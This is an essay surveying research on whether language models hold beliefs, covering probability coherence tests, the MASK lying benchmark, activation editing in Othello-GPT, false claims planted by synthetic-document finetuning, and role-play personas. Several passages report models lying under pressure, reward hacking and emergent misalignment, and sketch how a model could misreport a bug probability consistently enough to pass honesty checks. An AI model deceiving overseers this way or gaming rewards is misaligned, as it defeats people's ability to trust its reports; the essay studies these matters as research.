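Smolin and Wilder's test concerns one proposition at a time, so a model could pass it even if its degrees of belief in different propositions clashed. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) test for such clashes with questions about the future, such as whether a coming Spider-Man film will score at least 95% on a review site. A model shouldn't give this a higher probability than it gives a score of at least 90%. They ask related questions both in one chat and in separate chats. Separate chats are a harder test because the model can't see its other answers and adjust to them.

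Another rule, Bayes' rule, determines how much a degree of belief should change with new evidence. Suppose a model gives a patient a 20% chance of kidney disease and then learns of a positive test result. It also holds that the test is positive for 90% of people with the disease and 30% of people without it. Its new degree of belief should be

(0.2 × 0.9)/(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43

Filbry and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues asked models for the inputs to this calculation, worked out the result, and compared it with the models' own updated probabilities. Some ways of having a model take in evidence led to nearly the right update, while others led it to use a rule of thumb. But the rules of thumb often did better on the actual task.

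Suppose the model in the example gives 0.6 after the positive result, which breaks Bayes' rule. If the test is in fact positive for only 15% of healthy people, 0.6 is exactly right, and the model's mistake was to put that rate at 30%. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that the models' explicit assumptions about the world are often wrong. A model can therefore have a more accurate belief than its stated reasons support, as experienced doctors sometimes do.

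Filbry and colleagues also found that models generally break Bayes' rule but do far better when they can reason at length and run code. Exact coherence may be the wrong test, however. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that at most 0.21% of the pairs of propositions tested had perfectly coherent probabilities, although modest adjustments would usually have made them coherent.

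*Are language models rational?* (2024) questions whether models should be coherent at all. People's writing is full of contradictions, so a model that captures it properly should arguably have incoherent beliefs. This is a fair reason not to call every incoherence a malfunction. But interpretationists still need coherence, because attributing a belief to a model doesn't help us predict anything if its answers to one question are no guide to its answers to the next.

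These studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's study were also often inconsistent, and Pal and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier. The standards differ too. Pal and colleagues compare each bet with the stated probability, so a model that gives 60% and refuses a bet at odds of 2 to 1 fails their test. Smolin and Wilder let the probability at which a model changes its choice vary between decisions, so the same model can pass theirs if it reliably accepts that bet at 80%. Chen and colleagues study how beliefs change, which a test of fixed cases doesn't address. Yamin and colleagues found that models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on a test of whether their probabilities were coherent.

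Smolin and Wilder differ from Pal and colleagues on how far to trust a stated probability. Differences in model capability probably explain most of this, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's low score shows that more capable models aren't always more consistent. Giving the newest models the bets from the forecasting site would be a better test than comparing results across studies. The kind of task may also matter. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updating was roughly Bayesian early in a game but got worse as the game went on, whereas Smolin and Wilder asked only for single decisions.

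### How MASK separates lies from errors

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) distinguish lies from errors by first establishing what a model believes, which they do by asking it when it has no evident reason to lie. They collected over 1,500 prompts that pressure a model to state something false about a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. They also ask about each fact neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if it calls for a yes-or-no answer. If the neutral answers agree, they treat them as the model's belief and compare them with what the model says under pressure.

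| Neutral answers | Statement under pressure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 11.4%, 11.4%, 11.4% | 11.4% | Honest and accurate |
| 11.4%, 11.4%, 11.4% | 6% | Lie |
| 9%, 9%, 9% | 9% | Honest error |
| 9%, 9%, 9% | 11.4% | Lie, though the statement is true |
| 9%, 11%, 14% | 6% | No belief, so no lie |

By this standard, DeepSeek-V3 had no belief about Kalai's birthday and didn't lie about it, since its three answers disagreed.

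The leading models of early 2025 lied in 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63% (Grok 2) of the examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs but tended to lie more. A test of factual accuracy alone would not have shown this, and might have made the larger models look more honest.

The method depends on the neutral answers being sincere and on the pressure not changing the belief. Ren and colleagues therefore avoid prompts that claim to offer new evidence. But *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that one of the six types of scenario puts the facts in the prompt and has no neutral questions. For that type, Ren and colleagues have to assume that the model believes its prompt. They also don't check separately for an intention to mislead, but try to write situations in which a false statement could plausibly mislead someone.

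As a further check, they asked GPT-4o afterwards whether its statement had been true, in a way meant to remove the pressure. Its answers agreed with the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or dishonest. This is weaker support for MASK than it looks, because GPT-4o could recognise a statement as false on rereading it without having believed it was false when making it. Smolin and Wilder's results support MASK better, at least for strong models, because they show that a model's direct answer can be a good guide to many of its other choices.

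### What a sceptic can still deny

It is now hard to argue that a strong model's stated probabilities are unconnected with its choices. But, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge, a sceptic can accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything. Their test measures how well beliefs predict behaviour, so it settles the question only for someone who already thinks that belief is a pattern in behaviour.

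A very simple program could do even better on their test. Suppose it adds up a patient's risk factors, converts the total into a probability and compares that with the threshold in each prompt. One number would account for all its answers exactly, yet few people would say that it believes the patient is ill. Dennett could reply that it has a very minimal belief, like his thermostat, and that language models have richer ones because they can do the same with questions about werewolves and survey experiments. A representationalist would still ask whether a state inside the model plays the part of *z*. For Searle, none of this would show that the model has beliefs unless it could be conscious.

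As with probes, it is also unclear which proposition the model believes. The hidden number might be its degree of belief that the patient has kidney disease, or its degree of belief that a doctor would think so.

Consistency doesn't guarantee sincerity either. Yamin and colleagues point out that a sophisticated enough agent could misreport its beliefs and still pass their tests. For example, a model might believe that some code has a serious bug but want people to approve the code anyway. It could say the probability of a bug was 5%, refuse bets on a bug at 9 to 1 and recommend against further checks. All its answers would fit a *z* of 0.05, and if it gave the same answers to neutral questions, its false answer would count as an honest error under MASK.

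## Do changes to an internal state or a trained-in claim act as changes of belief?

Probe readings and consistent answers provide only correlational evidence of belief. A probe may detect information the model never uses, and answers may be consistent because the model is keeping up a lie. Researchers can test for belief more directly by changing an internal state while keeping the prompt the same. If the state is a belief, the model's conclusions and choices should change to fit the state's new content, which is roughly what Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use requires.

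Almost any damage to a network changes its output somehow, so the content of the change matters. Suppose we found a state in DeepSeek-V3 that seemed to represent Kalai's birthday as 3 July, and changed it to represent 3 October. If the state was a belief, the model should give his star sign as Libra and turn down a bet that he was born in summer. If only the date in its answer changed, the state was probably just a plan for what to output.

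### Editing a game board

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the best-known experiment of this kind with an analogy. Someone playing Othello hears calls that nearly always name legal next moves, and then finds two sorts of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the board. The seeds suggest that the caller is following the game. To find out whether the caller relies on them, we could move a seed and listen to the next call.

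Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, did the equivalent with Othello-GPT, the small network that learned only from lists of moves. They trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, while probes with one extra layer of calculation were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Because the probes with the extra layer might be working out the board themselves, Li and colleagues also tried them on a network with random weights. The error rate rose to about 26%, which suggests that the probes' accuracy on Othello-GPT depended mostly on what the network had learned.

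To edit the board, the researchers adjusted the activations in small steps, each time in the direction that raised the probability the probe assigned to the new colour. They had to repeat this at several layers because the later layers also draw on unedited activations from earlier moves, which partly restored the old colour.

After Black opens on F5, White can legally play D6, F4 or F6. If the disc on E5 were white, White could instead play C5, D6, E3, F4 or G5. Editing the network's internal state to make E5 white should therefore remove F6 from its predictions and add C5, E3 and G5. The network can't have memorised the right moves for this position, because Black's first move always turns a disc over and so no legal game contains it.

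Li and colleagues tested 1,000 edits that led to reachable positions and 1,000 that led to unreachable ones. They compared the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. The edits reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12 for reachable positions and from 2.59 to 0.06 for unreachable ones.

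*Agentic Large Language Models* still cautions against relying on the more powerful probes. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this worry by using linear probes with different categories. Othello-GPT records each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes for black and white were right about 75% of the time, while linear probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99.6%. Nanda and colleagues could then change a disc's recorded owner by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer, which left 0.10 errors per position. The failure of the first linear probes shows that a probe can miss information that is there if researchers sort it into the wrong categories.

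*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) found further support in several other kinds of network, and *MetaOthello* (2026) cites similar findings for chess. But the board only partly explains what Othello-GPT does. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, the network often had the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so simpler rules could be enough. Editing the network's internal board still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors per position, so the network probably uses both the board and simpler rules.

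Othello-GPT's internal board state clearly has a causal role that fits its content, but the network uses it only to predict moves. We can't ask the network who is winning or give it a reason to lose. The board state is therefore an excellent example of a representation that a network uses, but not a very rich example of a belief.

### Paris or New York

A language model can do much more with a piece of information. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) looked for belief-guided action in models such as Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. They were testing a proposed indicator of consciousness, though they don't claim the models are conscious.

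They define a belief as a representation of a concept that emerges in the activations in response to an input. The representation guides the response, but the model needn't take it to be true. For example, a prompt might contain the claim that the capital of France is New York, followed by a question about what the capital is. As the model reasons in writing before giving a final answer, representations of Paris and New York compete.

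To measure each one, they copy the activations from some point in the reasoning into a separate run, where they replace the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then writes about Paris, Paris counts as present at that point. A belief's dominance is the share of layers and positions where it is present. For questions like this one, the median difference between the true and false answers' scores in Gemma was as follows:

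| What the prompt added to the question | True answer's score minus false answer's |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 |
| A neutral mention ("New York is a city") | 0.34 |
| The false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 |
| The false claim, with no source | −0.35 |
| The false claim, from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* | −0.40 |
| The false claim, and an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 |

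To alter a belief, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took activations that contained the losing answer but not the winning one. They added these to the model's activations at regular intervals during the rest of the reasoning, stopping just before the final answer. In Gemma and Llama, this shifted the balance between the two answers in the intended direction in 67% to 85% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Adding random noise or unrelated concepts had no similar effect.

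In these figures, an intervention counted as a success if it reduced Paris's lead over New York even slightly, including when the model would still have answered "Paris". Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues report that the intervention could also flip the answer with the written reasoning held fixed. It also changed the model's ratings of how dominant a belief had been. To get these ratings without training a new network, they showed the model example questions with ratings and asked it to rate new ones. When they injected the false answer, the share of "high" ratings for that answer rose from 17% to 47%.

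The claim that beliefs guide action may seem circular if a belief is defined as whatever guides the response. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues reply that a representation can guide the next few words without affecting the final decision. This reply is fair, because the experiment could have found no effect on the decision.

But the definition leaves out much of what makes a belief. "New York" isn't a proposition, so it can't be true or false. A strong representation of New York might be part of the thought that it is the capital, or of the thought that the user wrongly says so. Averaging over the whole run reduces this problem, and the small effect of a neutral mention shows that the measure doesn't just count words. Still, the largest shift in the table came from an instruction to defer to the user, which a person could follow without changing her mind about France. The measure may be tracking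 which answer the model is preparing to give. It would help to ask the altered model which river runs through the French capital and see whether it names the Hudson.

### Training a false claim into a model

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran tests much like the question about the river. They gave 24 false claims to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, in three ways. Prompting states the claim in the context, in the most convincing of 20 versions. Mechanistic editing makes a targeted change to the weights so that, for example, the model completes a sentence about the best temperature for baking a cake with 450°F instead of 350°F. Synthetic document finetuning trains the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbook pages, that treat the claim as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

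They then checked whether the claim affected the model's answers to related questions. For the cake example, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the claim. In one test, they told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model argued with it over four turns.

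| Method | Spread to related questions | Survived challenge | Looked true to an ordinary truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Usually | Often not | Usually |
| Mechanistic editing | Rarely | Rarely | Less often |
| Synthetic documents | Usually | Usually | Usually |

Prompting and synthetic documents give similar results in the last column but different results under the challenges. An ordinary truth probe may therefore detect what a model is temporarily treating as true. Or perhaps the prompted model did believe the claim until the challenge gave it a reason to stop, as a person might drop a rumour on hearing that its source was unreliable.

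Synthetic documents worked worst for claims that contradict basic science or history, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. A model trained on this claim would use the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. False claims about recent events were easy to train in, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022. This is less impressive for events after the model's training data ended, because the original model often found the false version plausible already.

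In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues trained 20 false and 20 true claims into a smaller model. They then trained probes to find the false ones, testing each probe on a claim left out of its training. The probes caught most of the false claims, but missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

The fact that a probe can pick out a planted claim doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of this. But the probe also relied on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, which is more troubling because it suggests that the model may treat some planted claims as suppositions.

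Longer reasoning made little difference to whether a model kept a planted claim. Slocum and colleagues planted claims in Qwen3 32B, a model trained to reason at length, and prompted it to look for contradictions. In one case, its reasoning included the usual advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but its final answer was the planted 450°F. This could be a sign of firm belief, but they also found that the model rarely reversed any conclusion it reached early in its reasoning, whether true or false.

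Smith and colleagues point out that we still need the same tests we would use on any other belief to find out whether planting a claim worked, and that the model might be playing a role set by the documents. The result also depends on how the training is done. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports early experiments in which models stated a planted belief when asked directly but often didn't apply it in other tasks.

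### A belief that later training ignores

Passing all the behavioural tests may not be enough either. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) planted a claim about reward hacking, which means getting the reward for a task without doing the task, for example by ending a program before the tests run. Models that learn to do this in training can start to misbehave in unrelated situations, but telling them during training that hacking is acceptable in this case can prevent the wider misbehaviour.

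Jose and Stastny tried to achieve the same effect in advance. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents saying that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws. The model then described hacking favourably, applied the idea in related contexts and defended it in debate. Next they rewarded it for solving coding problems whose tests were wrong, so that it learned to hack.

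If the models had believed the documents, hacking should not have made them misbehave elsewhere. But they scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale of misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to hack without reading the documents. Models given the explanation in the prompt scored about the same as models that never learned to hack.

In a second experiment, the planted claim was that reward hackers tend to judge actions by their consequences, and this time it did shape what the model learned. After training on the same coding problems, the model gave many more consequentialist answers to ethical questions, whereas hacking had no such effect on the original model. Jose and Stastny conclude that the documents could create a new association but not override an old one. They tested only one model and one set of problems, and more documents might have had a stronger effect.

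This is good evidence that the usual tests of planted beliefs don't predict everything that matters about them, but weaker evidence that the model didn't believe the claim. Training changes weights whether or not the model draws any conclusion from what it is doing. Similarly, a person who sincerely believes that small lies are harmless may still become less honest by telling them every day. The comparison with prompting also fits poorly with the idea that beliefs are simply deep or shallow. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, models abandoned claims given in the prompt more easily than claims learned from documents, but here only putting the claim in the prompt prevented the wider misbehaviour.

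### Taking a reason away

Giving or withdrawing reasons can also change beliefs, and doing so tests whether a model's beliefs are properly connected. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, told models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. Candidates A, B and C scored 7, 9 and 5, and B had priority. After a model chose B, they withdrew the statement that B had priority and asked again. The answer should still be B, because B has the highest score.

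Ten open models with 4 to 32 billion weights got the first question right every time. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the scores required a new answer, but only 46.7% of the time when the original answer was still correct. Letting them reason briefly raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. Size doesn't explain the failures, since Llama 3.1 8B kept the correct answer 91% of the time and the larger Qwen3 14B only 17%.

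Many of the models seem to have treated the withdrawal of a reason as a withdrawal of the conclusion. They may have inferred that the person wanted a different answer, since people who take back a reason and repeat the question often do. But instructions to look again at the remaining evidence helped only a little. Training on similar examples raised accuracy by 44 percentage points on the same task when the answer should have stayed the same, while the gains on three other reasoning tasks averaged between 2 and 6 points. This suggests that the models learned a type of exercise more than they learned to keep track of reasons.

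Models can also be inconsistent in how they combine evidence. If one study would quadruple the odds of a hypothesis and an otherwise identical study with the opposite result would cut them to a quarter, the two together should leave the odds unchanged. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) compared the effect of such pairs with the effects of the two studies taken separately. For one version of Qwen3, the mismatch was 7.54 decibans, or a factor of almost six in the odds. Further training reduced the mismatch. Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, found that larger and more capable pretrained models followed Bayes' rule more closely.

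### Do norms of coherence apply?

These results count as failures only if models ought to be coherent. Thomas Hofweber and colleagues argue in *Are language models rational?* that some models ought to be and others needn't be. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but a toaster can't be, because no norm of reason applies to it.

They argue that a belief, unlike something merely imagined, is defective simply because it is false. Someone can imagine being the head chef of a French restaurant without any error, even if she isn't one. The states of a network that has only been pretrained are there to predict text, so they are defective only if they predict it badly. Even an accurate model of the world inside such a network wouldn't consist of beliefs, because a false model would serve its purpose better if it predicted the text better. But if developers then reward the network for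 being truthful, its states can acquire truth as an aim. They can then be beliefs, and norms of coherence apply to them.

To apply norms to a model's degrees of belief, Hofweber and colleagues first measure them. They ask the model whether a proposition is true, then divide the probability that it agrees by the total probability that it agrees or disagrees. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6, "no" 0.2 and evasive replies 0.2, the degree of belief is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. They accept that this method doesn't work for a model that lies.

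They then use a standard argument that anyone who aims at truth should have coherent degrees of belief. Suppose a model gives 0.6 both to "it is raining" and to "it isn't raining". We can measure its inaccuracy by squaring each number's distance from the truth (1 if the sentence is true, 0 if it is false) and adding the results. Whether or not it is raining, the total is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. If the model gave 0.5 to both, the total would be 0.50 either way. So the incoherent numbers are always less accurate than a coherent alternative.

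The weakest part of the argument is the step from training to aims. As Hofweber and colleagues admit, people who rate answers reward what they think is true rather than what is true. Rewards for answers that a program can check come closer to rewarding truth, but they cover few subjects. An interpretationist could also say that a model's training history doesn't matter if attributing beliefs to the model predicts what it does. The view also has the strange consequence that, of two models with the same weights, one could have beliefs and the other not because their developers had different purposes.

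Hofweber and colleagues distinguish planting a claim in a model from the model learning it from evidence. Editing or finetuning happens to a model rather than being a reasoned response by it, so the change is neither rational nor irrational. But afterward, the model's beliefs ought to fit together again. A model that now believes cakes bake at 450°F should also revise what it believes about ovens and burns. In 2024 they thought that norms for updating on evidence didn't yet apply, because it was unclear what would count as evidence for a language model. That view is harder to maintain for coding agents, which can learn from error messages.

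Even where norms of coherence apply, a contradiction is hard to interpret because it might be a failure of reasoning or an accurate record of contradictory training text. Hofweber and colleagues suggest training models on text whose coherence researchers can control.

### Belief or a habit of speech

A model that has only learned to talk as if cakes bake at 450°F should answer consistently with that claim when questions resemble its training documents, but often fail to when they don't. Slocum and colleagues' test with the oven code is therefore better evidence of belief than the answer to a direct question. But their documents came from a detailed description of a world where the claim was true, which included some of its consequences, so a model could have learned some of the related answers separately. The best test questions would be about consequences that appear in none of the documents.

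Changing the model's goal would be even more informative, because the same belief should lead to different actions when the goal is different, unlike a fixed habit. Suppose we ask the model to help a film crew burn a cake. If it believes that 450°F is the normal baking temperature, it should recommend something hotter. If it has only a habit of writing "450°F" near the word "cake", it may recommend 450°F again.

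We could then give the model evidence against the claim, such as measurements from a hundred bakeries. Its answers about oven wear and burns should change along with its answer about cakes. If we reveal that someone made up the measurements, the answers should change back, unless the model has other good evidence for 350°F.

The evidence would be even more convincing if changing a single internal state produced all these effects together. Li and colleagues showed this for Othello-GPT's predicted moves. They edited the model's internal state for one disc, which made several moves legal and others illegal at once, and the predictions changed to match. For a claim about cakes, the edit would have to change the recipe, the oven code, the maintenance estimate and the advice to the film crew, without changing the model's answers about bread.

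## Is the believer the network, one conversation or a character?

A language model will say that the Earth orbits the Sun, but if the prompt tells it to play Aristotle, it will say that the Sun orbits the Earth. The weights are the same both times. If the weights hold the beliefs, one believer has contradicted itself, unless it was only pretending. If each conversation has its own beliefs, two believers disagree. The believers could also be the characters, Aristotle and the assistant, or there may be no believer in either case.

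### Does a model believe what it says in character?

An actor who plays Aristotle doesn't come to believe Aristotle's astronomy. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether the same is true of models playing 15 characters from the past. For Darwin, they wrote false statements that he would have accepted, such as that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, and false statements on the same topics that he would have rejected. They put Llama 3.3 70B into character by prompting it, by giving it questions and answers about the character's life, or by training it on 300 answers in character. They scored the statements with a truth probe, on a scale where 0 is the model's average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones.

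With only a prompt, the model stayed in character in every test of its identity. But even training it on the 300 answers raised the scores of false statements the character would have accepted by only 0.05. When Sturgeon and colleagues challenged one of these false statements ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree."), the trained model stood by it 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements the character would have accepted. It often took back the false statement while staying in character.

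Two other kinds of training had larger effects. Open Character Training teaches a model a character's outlook from a written description and the character's reflections on itself. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model malicious in general.

| Training | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Stood by them when challenged | Reasoned from them |
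|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The shift in the last row was measured on different claims, which deny historical atrocities or endorse people who committed them, so it is only roughly comparable with the other rows. The probes may also track how plausible a statement sounds. Still, the probes and the challenges both indicate that a lightly trained role changes what a model says much more than what it relies on. That looks like pretence by something whose own view stays the same.

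Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) report what looks like a quite different result in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B's representations to separate right from wrong answers to yes-or-no questions. They then gave the model a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. On questions about consciousness, the probe's readings flipped back and forth with the side the model was playing.

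The right answer to "Do you experience qualia?" is disputed, so another of their conversations is easier to interpret, one in which a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma hadn't written this conversation, but after the researchers replayed it, Gemma's accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras and only from 99% to 95% on general facts. The probe's readings on the chakra questions flipped too.

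The results may differ partly because the probes were applied to different text. Sturgeon and colleagues scored statements in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues scored the model's own "yes" or "no", which is closer to measuring what the right reply would be. But Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results with statements placed in the model's own turn. Another possible reason is that the chakra conversation focused on the claims the researchers tested, whereas a prompt to play Darwin needn't mention the aether.

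Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model was playing a role and that its underlying knowledge or "beliefs" hadn't changed. They point out that science-fiction stories, where the pretence is explicit, had much less effect. This conclusion fits the model as a whole, which would answer correctly again in a new conversation. But if the believer is the single conversation, we could equally say that its beliefs about chakras changed.

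### A text predictor with no view of its own

Suppose we play twenty questions with a chatbot and ask it to think of an object. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that it produces answers that fit its earlier ones without committing to an object at the start. Many objects remain possible until the end, and if we regenerated its final answer, it might name a different one. They think the same is true of the characters it plays. At any point, many characters fit the conversation so far, and the model never settles on one.

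In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan writes that people also present different personas in different company, but that we assume each person has a stable self underneath. For language models, he says, it is "role play all the way down". On this view, the network that plays both Aristotle and the assistant has no opinion about the Sun.

The view explains the three dates for Kalai's birthday very well, but it is less convincing for today's assistants in general. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* compares models that have only been pretrained to a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a drawing after seeing only a fragment of it. Later training makes assistants much more consistent than those models. A model that writes down its object in hidden reasoning is also committed to it while that text stays in the context.

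Sturgeon and colleagues' results are also awkward for the view, because something kept marking the aether as false while the model played Darwin. Shanahan could reply that a store of information that every character draws on isn't a point of view. But when challenged, the model also took back false claims it had made as Darwin, so the information affected what it said. Perhaps this was the influence of the assistant, which is another character.

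### The weights or one conversation

The best argument that the weights are the believer is that most of the information a model can produce about Paris comes from training and is available in every conversation. If we say that Llama believes Paris is the capital of France, we can predict its answers to new users.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), rejects the model as the believer. According to Beckmann and Butlin, his reasons are that a model is an abstract function, doesn't change as a conversation goes on, and behaves too differently in different contexts to have one coherent outlook. He also rejects the hardware, because one machine may process many conversations at once and one conversation may move between machines in different states.

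Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. He credits it with "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether they are real beliefs. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares the virtual entity to an Amazon shopping cart, which several computers around the world maintain. Nobody thinks this makes the cart unreal, and we can rely on its contents to stay there.

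Goldstein and Lederman also interpret single conversations. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Goldstein and Lederman want to predict behaviour well without dividing the system too finely. They ascribe to a conversation the desires to be helpful, honest and harmless, along with any goals set by the prompt. This fits the Aristotle example well, because we can say that the conversation believes the Earth orbits the Sun and wants to play someone who denies it.

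The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that nothing in a conversation lasts long enough to be a believer. One reply might come from a data centre in Vancouver and the next from one in Virginia, with only the transcript in common, so he calls the lasting conversational partner an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin answer that far more than the transcript connects the steps of the computation. In Llama 3 70B, the calculation after 100 tokens can draw on 64,000 separate links to stored activations, each carrying 128 numbers.

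Some of that information looks like a plan. When Claude was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before it began the next line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The feature stayed available and steered the words towards the rhyme. When a conversation moves to another machine running the same model, that machine usually recalculates nearly identical activations from the transcript.

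If a different model took over after "His hunger", it would calculate its own activations and might finish with "habit". Chalmers counts one partner throughout, because the second model continues the same conversation. Beckmann and Butlin count two, because the first model's internal states are gone. If belief requires an internal state, Beckmann and Butlin seem to be right. If belief depends only on the pattern in the replies, and the second model carries on in much the same way, Chalmers's answer is at least as good.

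### Characters as believers

In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) complains that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics of conversations and neglects how people experience them. People who talk to a chatbot for a long time usually feel that they are getting to know someone, not a memory thread.

Beckmann and Butlin think that some characters are stable enough to be believers. They use "persona" only for a stable, recurring profile with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. The character of Darwin is too shallow a role to qualify, but the helpful assistant qualifies, and they think the malicious character behind emergent misalignment does too. Betley and colleagues discovered that character after they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of insecure code and it gave malicious answers to half of a set of unrelated questions.

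Researchers traced the change to persona vectors, directions in the activations that correspond to character traits. Strengthening the malicious direction makes a model behave badly on many subjects, and weakening it suppresses the behaviour. Beckmann and Butlin infer that the weights already contain many ways of responding and that a persona vector selects among them.

Lu and colleagues looked for an overall structure by having three models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost. Four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma 2 27B, but it took 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. In all three models, the main direction separated roles like teacher and librarian from roles like demon and nomad. This supports the idea that characters have an orderly internal basis, but not that they have sharp boundaries. Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge that the evidence for separate personas is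 still partial.

Chalmers uses the name Aura for the conscious, remarkable being that some users believe they have awakened in a chatbot. If an assistant gradually turns into Aura, one conversation may contain two believers. Or Aura may be a single believer that appears in many conversations, which would explain why a user who lost an account and coaxed Aura back might feel reunited with her.

Each version has a problem. If Aura begins halfway through a conversation, she starts with everything the assistant had stored. In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin edited the activations stored for the model's own earlier turns in an Aura conversation, then asked ten times who it was. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a "language model" every time with it. A persona therefore seems to depend partly on the memory of the conversation, which makes it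 harder to treat the two as separate.

If Aura is one believer across conversations, one user could persuade her that some recent event happened while another persuades her that it didn't. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times because of different experiences. The comparison is imperfect because a person can remember her earlier opinion and reconsider it, whereas no information passes between Aura's two conversations.

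In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) give another argument that the believer is the character. They imagine Roberta and Callum playing Dungeons and Dragons. Callum can predict what Roberta's character, the Ruthless Queen, will do from the Queen's desires. But he can predict it equally well from Roberta's desire to keep the game going and her beliefs about the Queen, so he need not suppose that the Queen has a mind too. Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot's character has no player like Roberta behind it, because the network has no coherent psychology apart from the character. They conclude that the beliefs must belong to the character, which exists in the exchange between user and model.

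The user is not simply imagining the chatbot's character, because the chatbot gives replies that people can check their predictions against. In the film *Cast Away*, the castaway does imagine the character of Wilson, the volleyball he talks to, and two people who predicted Wilson's replies would have no way to check their predictions.

This is a good argument that the assistant has beliefs but a poor one that Darwin does. We can predict that Darwin will give up the aether when challenged if we suppose that something with modern beliefs is playing him. That something, which may be only the assistant, corresponds to Roberta in the game.

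The candidates give different verdicts when two outputs conflict:

| Believer | It contradicts itself when | Two believers disagree when |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | the same model sincerely asserts opposite things in any two conversations | two different models do |
| One conversation | it asserts both things without changing its mind | two conversations do, even with the same model |
| A persona within one conversation | it asserts both while that persona is active | the persona changes, or the conversations are separate |
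| A persona across conversations | the assistant asserts opposite things to two users | two personas of the same model do |
| Nobody | never | never, except as characters in a novel disagree |

### Five lines of reasoning about one patient

Smolin and Wilder found that a single number could account for most of a strong model's answers about a case. They also tested whether that number belongs to the model or to one instance, using 30 cases from each of their three domains and two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For example, they asked a model five times how likely it was that a patient had kidney disease, and had it write out its reasoning each time without requiring a number. The five lines of reasoning differed because each word is chosen partly at random. After each one, they asked for a probability five times, which gave 25 answers per case.

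About half the variation among a case's answers depended on which line of reasoning the model had followed. The measure is

share = *V*<sub>lines</sub> / (*V*<sub>lines</sub> + *V*<sub>answers</sub>)

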